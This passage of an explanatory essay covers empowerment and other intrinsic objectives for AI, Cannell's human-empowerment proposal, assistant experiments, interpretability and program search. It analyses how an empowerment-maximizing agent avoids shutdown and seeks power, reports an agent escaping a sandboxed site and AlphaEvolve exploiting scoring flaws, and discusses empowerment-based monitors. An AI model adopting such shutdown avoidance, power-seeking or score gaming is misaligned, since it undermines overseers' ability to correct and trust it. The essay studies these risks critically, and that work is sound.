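$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)}\,\big[H(S_T\mid s)-H(S_T\mid a,s)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ is a sequence of $T$ actions, $S_T$ is the state after the last action, and $H$ is uncertainty in bits. An onlooker who doesn't know what the agent will do has uncertainty $H(S_T\mid s)$ about the final state. Once the onlooker learns the actions, $H(S_T\mid a,s)$ remains. The maximum runs over $p(a)$, the probability that the agent chooses each sequence. Empowerment is therefore the most influence the agent could have over the final state, whether or not the agent uses it.

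Suppose a storm will carry a boat to one of 13 harbors at random, whatever the crew does. The boat's destination is very uncertain, but knowing the crew's actions doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so the crew's empowerment is zero. Television static doesn't attract an agent that seeks empowerment, because the agent can't influence the static either.

Empowerment is simple to calculate when every action has a certain result. It is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can reach. Suppose an agent on a large grid can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay put, and looks two steps ahead. It has 25 possible sequences of actions, but some lead to the same place, such as north then east and east then north. Together they reach 13 different cells: its own, the four next to it and eight that are two steps away. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ 13, or about 3.7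 bits.

| Situation | Possible outcomes after two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Switched off | 1 | 0 bits |

An agent that follows this measure leaves the corner and moves toward open space.

### Why survival becomes part of the aim

Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it reasons that it would then play less chess. An agent that maximizes its own empowerment doesn't need this reasoning, because being switched off has the lowest possible value by definition.

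Suppose a supervisor will switch off the grid agent with probability $q$ before it can move. On the open floor, its empowerment is then

$$(1-q)\times 3.70 \text{ bits}.$$

A 10% chance of shutdown reduces the agent's empowerment in the open to 3.33 bits. If the supervisor can't reach the corner, the agent gets 2.58 bits there for certain, so it should retreat to the corner once the chance of shutdown in the open exceeds about 30%. Unlike last week's learning progress, empowerment always depends on some of the future, if only the next two steps. A short horizon still limits the incentive to avoid shutdown, because a two-step agent has no reason to prevent a shutdown planned for next month.

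Control over its surroundings also increases an agent's empowerment. A key to a locked room adds outcomes the agent can reach, as does a second instrument or an administrator's password. Theorems on power-seeking show that such things are useful for many other goals too, but here they count directly toward what the agent maximizes. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that training an assistant to empower itself would create a general power-seeking agent.

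The definition also has a loophole. Klyubin and colleagues originally measured an agent's influence on its own later observations. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell points out that on this measure, a command that repeats whatever the agent types would score extremely well. Ten freely chosen letters would give 47 bits, far more than walking around the grid, though the agent would have changed only its own screen. Measuring influence on the state of the world instead mostly removes this loophole.

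Another loophole comes from taking the maximum over all possible actions. Some short strings of characters would give anyone who typed them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The definition counts that money as within the agent's reach, even though the agent cannot find the strings. Compression progress had a similar problem with encrypted data.

### Estimating empowerment in larger worlds

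For a small world with known rules, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can compute empowerment by repeatedly adjusting the probability of each action sequence. This soon becomes impractical as the sequences get longer, since the grid agent has 25 sequences of two steps but almost ten million of ten steps.

In their experiments with people, Du and colleagues used a substitute that takes less computation. From each state, their program simulates ten random futures and measures how widely the final positions vary. This works only if chance affects all states about equally. In the storm, the final positions would vary widely, so the substitute would give a high value even though there is no control.

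Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead train a neural network to recognize consequences. The network sees a state, an action and several possible futures, and learns to pick the one that really followed. It also learns to do this without seeing the action. The difference between the two scores estimates

$$\log_2\frac{P(\text{future}\mid \text{state},\text{action})}{P(\text{future}\mid\text{state})}.$$

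For example, if knowing the action makes the actual future four times as likely, the action scores 2 bits. Myers and colleagues call the average score over many actions and futures "effective empowerment."

Effective empowerment measures the influence of the choices an agent actually makes, which can differ greatly from the influence it could have. On the open floor, an agent that picks both steps at random has 3.54 bits, slightly below the maximum of 3.70. An agent that always walks north has zero, because the onlooker already knows what it will do. Using effective empowerment solves the cryptocurrency problem, since the agent never types the winning strings, but it also assigns no value to an emergency exit that nobody has used.

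*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adapts this method to agents that read and write text. Simple counting fails with text because it treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states. The paper's program, EELMA, first converts each text into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. In grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, the researchers could also calculate the true values. EELMA's estimates ranked states in nearly the same order as the true values, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match.

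The agents' empowerment depended on how well they could think. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. They therefore propose empowerment as a test of general ability that doesn't require anyone to write tasks.

Empowerment rose with task performance on three of four realistic websites, though the comparison covered only four models, all now old. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices. One model had a high empowerment score on a copy of Reddit partly because it left the copy and browsed the real internet in 40% of its attempts. In a customer-service test where every model did badly, the smallest model had the highest empowerment score because it kept inventing invalid commands, each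 of which produced a different error message.

The result most relevant to safety came from a website where the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could do its work. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, while invalid attempts scored −0.09. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative score is an approximation error. The gap suggests that a monitor could detect an agent gaining access without a list of every kind of access. But such a monitor would raise false alarms over varied error messages. It could also miss an agent that gains power by persuading people, since Song and colleagues note that their measure doesn't capture influence over others' beliefs and decisions.

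### Cannell's argument for empowering people

An agent that maximizes its own empowerment may be dangerous, but designers could have it maximize ours instead. Cannell argues that this would be almost enough to make advanced AI safe. People want different things, but nearly any long-term goal is easier to reach with more health, wealth, knowledge and time. An AI therefore "simply needs to empower us" and doesn't need a detailed model of human values.

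Bostrom presented his instrumental convergence thesis as a warning, and Cannell uses it as the basis for a design. He expects any very capable AI to be able to estimate empowerment and to model both itself and other agents. A selfish AI would predict possible futures, find itself in each one and estimate its own empowerment there. An altruistic AI would do the same calculation for other people. If that is the only difference, most objections to building an altruistic AI would apply equally to a selfish one.

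Cannell accepts that an AI that wants to empower people would at first seek power just as a selfish one would, because it can do more for them if it is powerful itself. During that time, people couldn't tell the two apart by what they said or did. Cannell suggests testing AIs in simulated worlds, where the two kinds' plans would diverge sooner, and examining their internal workings. The proposal therefore keeps the incentives to survive and gather resources, and makes safety depend on whom the AI eventually uses those resources to benefit.

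One of Steven Byrnes's objections to Cannell's post is that an AI that maximized someone's empowerment would have that person save money and never spend it, because money gives people options only until they spend it. Myers and colleagues give a similar example. Having a child limits where a family can go on vacation, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children.

Cannell agrees that the argument favors saving, and suggests making the AI value the near future as much as the person does. The AI could also learn people's short-term wishes directly and use empowerment only for the long term. This is a reasonable fix, but it requires some of the modelling of human values that the proposal was meant to avoid.

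Byrnes's objection about manipulation is harder to answer. Suppose an AI spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to someone on Tuesday, which is good. If it instead spends Monday brainwashing the person to want more power, so that they gather more resources themselves from Tuesday on, that is bad. The person ends up with more options in both cases, and Byrnes doesn't see how the formula would distinguish them.

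Cannell replies that a superhuman AI could make someone rich more efficiently than by brainwashing them to earn more. But this objects to brainwashing only as inefficient, not as harmful, so the AI would do it whenever it became efficient. In the same post, Cannell describes using clever words to push people toward greater empowerment as "fairly low hanging fruit". He also expects that the AI would eventually want to change parts of people's minds, once their minds limit what they can do, and trusts that such changes would probably be in their long-term interest.

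The two also disagree about why people want options. Cannell thinks that curiosity, social status and even fun mostly serve empowerment, and that the values furthest from it are the most likely to change anyway. Byrnes answers that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves, even if evolution favored these desires because they led to power. Whether a future full of powerful beings is good depends on the values that depart from empowerment.

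Byrnes also doubts that an AI would have a clear idea of empowerment. Byrnes doesn't know, for example, how to spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. An idea learned from everyday examples may give no guidance in a very different future. Cannell responds that designers would build the measure of empowerment into the AI's objective, so the AI wouldn't have to learn the idea from examples.

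Cannell's case is most convincing for goals that are distant and unknown. Someone who will choose a career in ten years probably benefits from health, money and education now. But the argument covers only the period before the choice. Choosing nearly always means giving up some options, and an assistant that measures only how many options remain will score that as a loss.

### Assistants that empower people

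Experiments with simple assistants show both the benefit and the problem. Du and colleagues simulated a person trapped by blocks in a grid, with an assistant that could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. One version guessed the goal from the person's movements, while the other moved the blocks so that the person could reach more places.

When the person was boxed in at the center, an assistant that guessed the person's goal succeeded every time if it considered only two goals and one of them was right. The person then reached the goal in 2.6 steps on average. When the assistant considered every cell as a possible goal, its success rate fell to 50%. It sometimes put a block on the actual goal, and the person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues. The empowering assistant succeeded in all 100 trials, but the person took 4.8 steps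 on average. Empowerment therefore has the greatest advantage over guessing when the assistant has a poor idea of what people want.

Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the flags. People landed successfully 17% of the time with a copilot trained only on the game's score, and 33% of the time with one whose training also rewarded their empowerment, estimated with the easier-to-compute substitute. The second copilot had learned to keep the craft steady, which made it easier to steer.

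When the empowerment reward was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered without ever landing, because a craft can go in many more directions from the air than from the ground. This illustrates Byrnes's point about saving and spending in a system far simpler than anything Cannell had in mind.

A horizon that is too short also causes trouble. Cannell describes an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tried to maximize another agent's choices in a maze. The other agent wanted to go down a narrow tunnel to a reward at the end. The assistant got out of the way when its horizon was long enough, but with a shorter horizon it blocked the entrance because the tunnel offered few options.

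Myers and colleagues looked for conditions under which empowering people also helps them get what they want. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be a person's effective empowerment, added up over time with later moments counting less, and $J$ the reward they obtain on average over all the goals they might have. They proved that, for a long enough horizon,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J,$$

where $e$ is about 2.72 and $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks better actions over worse ones. More empowerment thus guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward. The proof assumes that the person could eventually reach every state and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all of them. Real goals are rarely like that. Most ways of arranging the food and plates in a kitchen are no use to anyone, and an average over goals promises nothing to a person with one particular goal.

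They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate people played the human's part. The table shows the average score with each kind of assistant.

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Inferring the player's reward | Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
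| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in all three kitchens, though no real people took part. In one kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the player put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. The random assistant is a more informative comparison than the older method, which did worse than random in every kitchen.

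Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that help people write code. These assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. The researchers wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops where the programmer has a decision to make.

Their method starts from finished programs. It cuts a program off at a random point and asks a language model how predictable the following text is. It then finds the longest continuation whose total surprise stays below a threshold $\eta$:

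$$-\log P(\text{continuation}\mid\text{program so far})<\eta.$$

The assistant trains on that continuation and learns to stop there. Writing predictable text gives the programmer little influence over the result, so having the assistant write it leaves the programmer with the choices that matter more.

In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would prefer this assistant to an untrained model limited to short suggestions. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other model's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. It also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. The preference may therefore be partly due to fewer interruptions.

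The researchers also had a language model, Gemma 3 27B, play the programmer on 554 competition problems. With a small Llama model as the assistant, Gemma solved 17.6% of them when the assistant had received the new training and between 6% and 7% with the alternatives. When a larger Llama model played the programmer, it solved 28.2% with the new training and at most 17.0% with the alternatives.

These results support a modest version of human empowerment. The coding assistant learns from fixed examples which text to write and when to stop. It doesn't predict a person's future or search for ways to increase their options, so it has no reason to gather power on their behalf. We can therefore infer little from its success about the far more capable planner that Cannell proposes. Predictability is also only a rough guide to importance, because a predictable line of code can still contain a serious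 mistake.

### Effects on bystanders

An assistant that increases one person's options can reduce someone else's. For example, a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager makes it harder for everyone else to meet. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect in small grids with a user, an assistant that helps the user, and a bystander with their own goals. Boxes and walls could block the user or the bystander.

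They generated 400 layouts and trained assistants either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
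| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in different ways. One assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not have helped the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

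The last row of the table is somewhat encouraging for empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and removed it by freezing the bystander. The empowerment-maximizing assistant already modeled the bystander as moving at random, so it gained less from stopping them. A more capable assistant therefore does not necessarily do more harm, but that depends on its objective. The percentages also weight small and large losses equally.

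One remedy is to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. The researchers tested this on 106 layouts where helping only the user had harmed the bystander. The bystander's empowerment increased in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user earned considerably less reward. Someone also has to decide how much weight to give each person. That is manageable with two people in a grid, but the laboratory system would need weights for every chemist who shares its instruments and anyone living downwind.

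### Rejecting moves that are hard to undo

Empowerment could also serve as a limit on a system that pursues some other goal. A robot at the bottom of a stairwell with a broken wheel can do very little, so a sharp drop in its empowerment is a warning that it may not recover. *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Anže Rifel, 2025) proposes a safety filter based on empowerment that works while the robot runs. The filter would estimate the robot's empowerment after each possible move and penalize or reject moves that reduce it too far, so engineers wouldn't have to list every dangerous place in advance.

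On the grid, a filter that requires at least 1 bit of empowerment would let the agent enter a corner but keep it out of a pit with no exit. Above that level, the agent would gain nothing from more options, so the filter gives it much less reason to seek power than maximizing empowerment would. Rifel plans to test the idea on a balancing pendulum and on a robot arm that must avoid forbidden areas. The proposal gives expected results but no measurements yet.

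The filter would have a serious flaw if engineers applied it without exceptions. A switched-off robot has zero empowerment, so the filter would stop the robot from moving to a dock where someone will turn it off. The filter would also protect only the robot's own options. If the laboratory system poured a colleague's only sample down the sink, its own empowerment might not change.

Other filters check whether an action can be undone, rather than calculating empowerment. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes earlier systems that switch a robot to a backup policy whenever they can't confirm that it could recover from its next action. For software agents, *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into five classes by how fully someone could reverse or compensate for their effects. By default, the agent must ask permission before taking any action in the three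 classes that are hardest to reverse. This approach can account for losses to other people that a measure of the agent's own options would miss, such as those caused by a public message that people read before the agent deletes it.

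## Whether internal criteria lead to understandable designs

A filter that blocks irreversible actions gives people time to correct a mistake, but they still have to find it. That is easier if the system builds things from parts that people understand. None of the four internal criteria rewards such parts directly, so we have to inspect what systems have built to learn whether the criteria lead to them. The questions drawn from Flint's essay can guide the inspection: whether the work refines its objective, whether it separates and reuses parts, whether an explanation comes with the result, and whether candidates come from understanding or from trying many of them.

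### Pictures that people bred

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures between 2008 and about 2016. It displayed 15 pictures at a time, a visitor picked the ones they liked, and the site bred a new set from those. Visitors published nearly 10,000 pictures and could continue from one another's. They often had no fixed target, so someone breeding pictures of an egg could notice that one looked like a teapot and carry on from there. Human interest therefore guided the search, as a language model does in OMNI.

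Every picture came from a small neural network that takes a position on the canvas and returns a color. Running the network at every position draws the picture, so the picture shows everything the network can do. Researchers can also plot a single neuron's activity at each position to see its contribution as a picture. A language model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to examine its outputs or neurons this completely.

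Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, used these networks to find out how much two networks with the same output can differ inside. They rearranged the network that draws a skull into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then made a copy with random weights, the numbers that set how strongly neurons affect one another. They used gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, to train the copy to draw the same skull. They did the same for a butterfly and an apple.

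The two skulls look the same, but the networks produce them differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, the patterns are irregular, and the left and right halves match only in the final layer.

The researchers then changed one weight at a time and watched how the picture changed. In the evolved skull, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes an eye wink, but the picture remains a skull. In the evolved apple, one weight swings the stem without changing the fruit. In the trained copies, changing a weight usually warps the skull and breaks its symmetry, or alters the apple's body, stem and color together.

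Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of organization unified and factored, because it stores each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. They call the second kind fractured and entangled. A much smaller example shows what "unified" means. Both of these functions compute the absolute value of $x$ when $k$, $a$ and $b$ are all 1:

$$f(x)=k\,\big[\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)\big], \qquad g(x)=a\max(0,x)+b\max(0,-x).$$

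In $f$, $k$ sets the slope on both sides, so changing it gives another symmetric function. $g$ is symmetric only because $a$ and $b$ happen to be equal, so changing either one alone destroys the symmetry. No test of their outputs could tell the two functions apart before such a change.

A network's organization also affects how much it forgets when it learns something new. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly trained networks toward a variation and back, using only part of a picture or function, and then checked the part they had left out. Such training normally damages the omitted part. Networks from Picbreeder, and networks the researchers built by hand to be unified, were damaged substantially less by the same training method. This advantage depended on choosing variations that suited the network. For example, when the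 new slope of the absolute-value function was too far from the old one, training could break the symmetry even in a hand-built network.

The tidy organization likely comes in part from the order of discovery. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical long before they looked like faces, and looked like faces before they looked like skulls, so later features could build on earlier ones. The network trained by gradient descent had the skull as its target from the start. But Picbreeder's networks also started small and grew, and they changed by random mutation instead of gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues point to a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, who ran the same kind of evolution with Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the lack of a target mattered more than the method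 of changing the networks, though size is only an indirect sign of poor organization.

Three pictures chosen from thousands are a small sample, and the networks are tiny. The researchers also selected which weight changes to print, though they tried to show both kinds of network at their best and released all the others. The biggest obstacle to generalizing is that people did the selecting. People like symmetry, and a Picbreeder visitor sees how a picture varies before choosing what to breed next, so their choices may favor networks that change coherently. An automated laboratory would need another way to make those choices.

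Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, replaced the visitors with models that process both images and text. The models' collections were more repetitive than the human one. With the default settings, a collection of 2,000 pictures usually contained dozens of slight variations on the same form. Models given a record of their last ten steps published large numbers of nearly identical soda cans viewed from above. Giving the models 1,000 different personalities raised the variety of subjects to the human level, but uninterpretable patterns then made up 10–20% of the pictures. Earle and colleagues measured the pictures and their ancestry but not how the networks were organized, so it remains unknown whether selection by models would also produce well-organized networks.

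### Neurons with one main job

Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models are fractured too. GPT-3, for example, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had learned addition separately for different objects. GPT-4 could do both, but it may still be fractured, because a network can give all the right answers and be fractured inside.

Research from late 2026 on the internals of language models is more hopeful. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable, whereas many researchers had believed that single neurons usually mix unrelated concepts. A famous early example was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, when each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% have two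 related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

In Cammarata's account, many neurons look mixed because their jobs grow in related steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single job.

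Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has many groups of neurons, called experts, and uses only some of them for each piece of text. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92% of activations in the experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and used its description to simulate its strong activations. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired. The researchers accept that some neurons do mix concepts.

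A neuron's role can look less coherent than it is if researchers examine only what activates the neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also examined what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" when the text concerns either John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or the author of the fourth Gospel. The model reuses this neuron to supply the same name for two unrelated topics.

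Evidence from outside these two companies also supports studying neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features that researchers extract by training a second model. Flint expected search to produce unwieldy results because most possible networks are unwieldy. These findings weaken that argument, since gradient descent evidently doesn't sample possible networks at random.

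They don't contradict the Picbreeder comparison, however. Each half of the function $g$ has one job that is easy to describe, yet $g$ still stores the same slope twice. A network could likewise consist of neurons that each have a clear job and still contain several separate procedures for addition. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between describing what is inside a network and judging how well it is organized.

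The number of parts is another obstacle. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons each Gemma 3 model must keep active per token (a word or piece of a word) to keep its error from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of neurons fell from 38% to 22%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The exact figures may be unreliable, since this is a first post by a little-known author, but nobody can keep track of anywhere near 286,000 parts at once. Flint's definition of a comprehensible artifact requires understandable parts and a limited amount of construction joining them, and a large language model meets at most the first requirement.

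Readable descriptions can also be wrong. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several popular methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Testing whether a description predicts a neuron's activity, as Tigges and colleagues did, partly guards against this. The descriptions already have some practical use. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in altered models, but they usually did worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

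In all this work, people or their research agents wrote the explanations after training. Ordinary training may produce more understandable parts than Flint expected, but it doesn't produce the explanations.

### Rewarding a network for compressible parts

Designers can also push training toward tidier parts. Sheppard and colleagues add a second network that tries to redraw each neuron's pattern after squeezing it down to a few numbers. The main network then minimizes

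$$\text{error on the task} + \lambda\times\text{error in the redrawing},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pressure. A symmetrical pattern is easier to redraw than an irregular one. The second network trains only on what it already redraws best, because otherwise it would adapt to the messy patterns instead of making the main network change them.

On the Picbreeder butterfly, the method produced more symmetrical neurons than ordinary training, though not from every random starting point. The researchers then trained networks like those used in language models on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Networks often memorize the training examples on this kind of task long before they can solve new ones. Ordinary training took a median of 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems, and the best version of the method took 8,000.

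These step counts leave out the extra computation for the second network. In some versions, a second network with fixed random weights also made learning two to three times faster. Part of the benefit may therefore come from limiting how varied the patterns can be rather than from recognizing regularities in them.

The experiment tests compressibility as an addition to a fixed objective and doesn't use compression progress to decide what the networks should learn. Kumar and colleagues also argue that compression alone isn't enough for good factoring. The shortest network that draws one skull doesn't need a separate control for the jaw, because a single picture doesn't show that jaws move. Separating parts is more useful when a system has many related things to compress.

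### Building a library from solved problems

Library learning gives a system many related things to compress, namely its own solutions. Kevin Ellis, Catherine Wong and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *DreamCoder* (2021). The system receives a set of tasks, each with examples of what a correct program should do, and a small set of basic functions. It then repeats four steps:

1. **Solve.** It searches for short programs that fit the examples, while a neural network suggests which functions to try.
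2. **Compress.** It rewrites the solutions in many equivalent ways and looks for shared pieces. If turning a piece into a new function shortens the library and the solutions taken together, the function joins the library.
3. **Practice.** It trains the neural network on the tasks it has solved and on invented tasks, which it makes by running random programs built from the new library.
4. **Return.** It tries the unsolved tasks again with the larger library.

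Suppose the laboratory system has solved three small tasks with these routines:

- heat 60, stir 5, cool 20, filter, weigh
- heat 80, stir 5, cool 20, filter, photograph
- heat 95, stir 5, cool 20, filter, dissolve

Counting every word and number as one symbol, each of the three routines has eight symbols, for a total of 24. The system can define a function, crystallize *T*, as "heat *T*, stir 5, cool 20, filter". The definition takes nine symbols, including the name and the *T* after it. The first routine becomes "crystallize 60, weigh", which has three symbols. The other two also shrink to three each, so the total including the definition is 18.

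In Flint's terms, the system has factorized its work. The new function is a separate part with a short description: given a temperature, it produces filtered crystals. A chemist can use it without remembering the stirring time. If only one routine had needed the function, creating it would have raised the total from 8 symbols to 12, so the system has a reason to create only functions that it reuses.

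The library also makes harder tasks feasible. Crystallizing a substance, dissolving it, crystallizing it again and weighing it takes 16 symbols in the original language and 6 with the new function. If each position could hold any of 20 symbols, the system would have to search about $20^{16}\approx 7\times10^{20}$ sequences. With the new function as a 21st symbol, it would have to search $21^6$, or about 86 million.

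DreamCoder's own results show the same effect on a larger scale. While solving tasks about lists of numbers, it learned functions for filtering a list, finding its largest element and finding its *n*th largest element. These let it write a short sorting program. The same program written in the original functions would contain 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search would take more than $10^{72}$ years to find it.

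Many of the parts DreamCoder learned match human concepts. In one experiment, it began with arithmetic and general operations on lists and had to find 60 formulas from physics and mathematics. It first built vector operations, such as adding and multiplying vectors. It then found a general pattern for inverse-square laws, which it used for both gravity and the force between electric charges. It solved 93% of the tasks. The choice of tasks helps explain this match. The formulas came from students' reference sheets, so people had already chosen problems that vectors and inverse-square laws describe well.

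DreamCoder doesn't name its functions in words, so a reader has to work out what each one means. In *LILO* (2023), Gabriel Grand, Lionel Wong and colleagues had a language model write a name and a description for each new function. These make a library easier to use, but the compression step rewards short code whether or not the descriptions are accurate.

Later systems that use language models have had mixed results. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025), Žiga Kovačič, Celine Lee and colleagues had a system reorganize several separate programs around a shared library. The system generated many versions and picked one based on its length and whether the programs still worked. It compressed the code 1.6 to 2 times as much as other coding agents did, so a system can factor out shared code by search.

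Adding functions to a library doesn't help if the system never uses them, and a library is evidence of factorization only if later solutions call its functions. In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), Ian Berlot-Attwell, Frank Rudzicz and Xujie Si examined LEGO-Prover, which stores small theorems for use in later proofs. They found no evidence that it directly reused the stored theorems, and its advantage disappeared once they counted the extra computation.

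### Readable code from a fixed score

Some systems produce readable code without any pressure toward shorter or tidier solutions. AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov, Ngân Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, starts with a program and a scoring function that people supply. It repeatedly prompts a language model to modify earlier programs, runs the new versions and keeps promising ones for later rounds. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm uses.

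It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. Let $c$ be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that a job needs, and $m$ the fraction of its free memory. Each machine gets the score

$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and a higher score is better. According to Google DeepMind, the rule recovers about 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because people can read, debug and predict it.

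Anyone who knows some algebra can work out part of what the rule does. A job that needs 20% of a machine's free processor capacity and 20% of its free memory scores −2.4. If the same job needs 10% of the free processor capacity and 40% of the free memory on another machine, it scores −4.75 there. The rule therefore favors machines on which the job would use similar shares of the free processor capacity and memory. That makes sense, because a machine with plenty of free memory but no processor capacity can't take another job.

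It isn't clear from the formula why it works so well on Google's jobs. When the two fractions are equal, it favors emptier machines, while a common packing rule called best fit favors the fullest machine that still has room. An engineer could find out why the evolved rule does better by removing one term at a time and rerunning the jobs in simulation, but AlphaEvolve stops once it has a good score. A language model may add comments that explain its code, but the selection doesn't favor accurate comments, because deleting them or making them false would leave the score unchanged.

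AlphaEvolve's process is partly like design. The language model proposes changes using what it has learned about programming and mathematics, so the candidates are far from random. But the objective stays fixed, and the system may test thousands of candidates. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 problems and found that it was good at exploiting flaws in the scoring. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians involved, describes a problem about polygons in which certain distances between corners had to be equal. The scoring program allowed tiny rounding errors, so AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place, where the distances were too small to tell apart. The researchers had to revise the objective themselves.

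Readable code makes it easier for people to notice such tricks and to learn from good solutions. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, worked on the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Bernardino Romera-Paredes, Mohammadamin Barekatain and colleagues report that they studied one of its programs and noticed an unexpected symmetry in the solutions. They then restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry and got a better result. People could supply this factorization because FunSearch had produced a program instead of a list of points.

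Some later systems add an internal criterion to the fixed score. ShinkaEvolve, which Robert Lange, Yuki Imajuku and Edoardo Cetin introduced in 2025, saves computation by rejecting candidates that are too similar to earlier ones before testing them. It found a very good way to pack 26 circles into a square after testing only about 150 programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar loop to an agent's own code. Rewarding novelty can reduce the number of trials, but the resulting programs can be just as hard to understand as earlier ones.

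### The criteria against the four questions

These experiments don't compare the internal criteria on one common problem, so some of the ratings below rest on argument alone.

Learning progress rewards a fall in error however the system achieves it, so a tangled model that improves as fast as a tidy one gets the same reward. Tidy parts could still help later, since Lehman and Stanley found that unified networks suffer less damage from new training. A system with a long horizon might therefore build them, but one that measures only the last week's progress would not.

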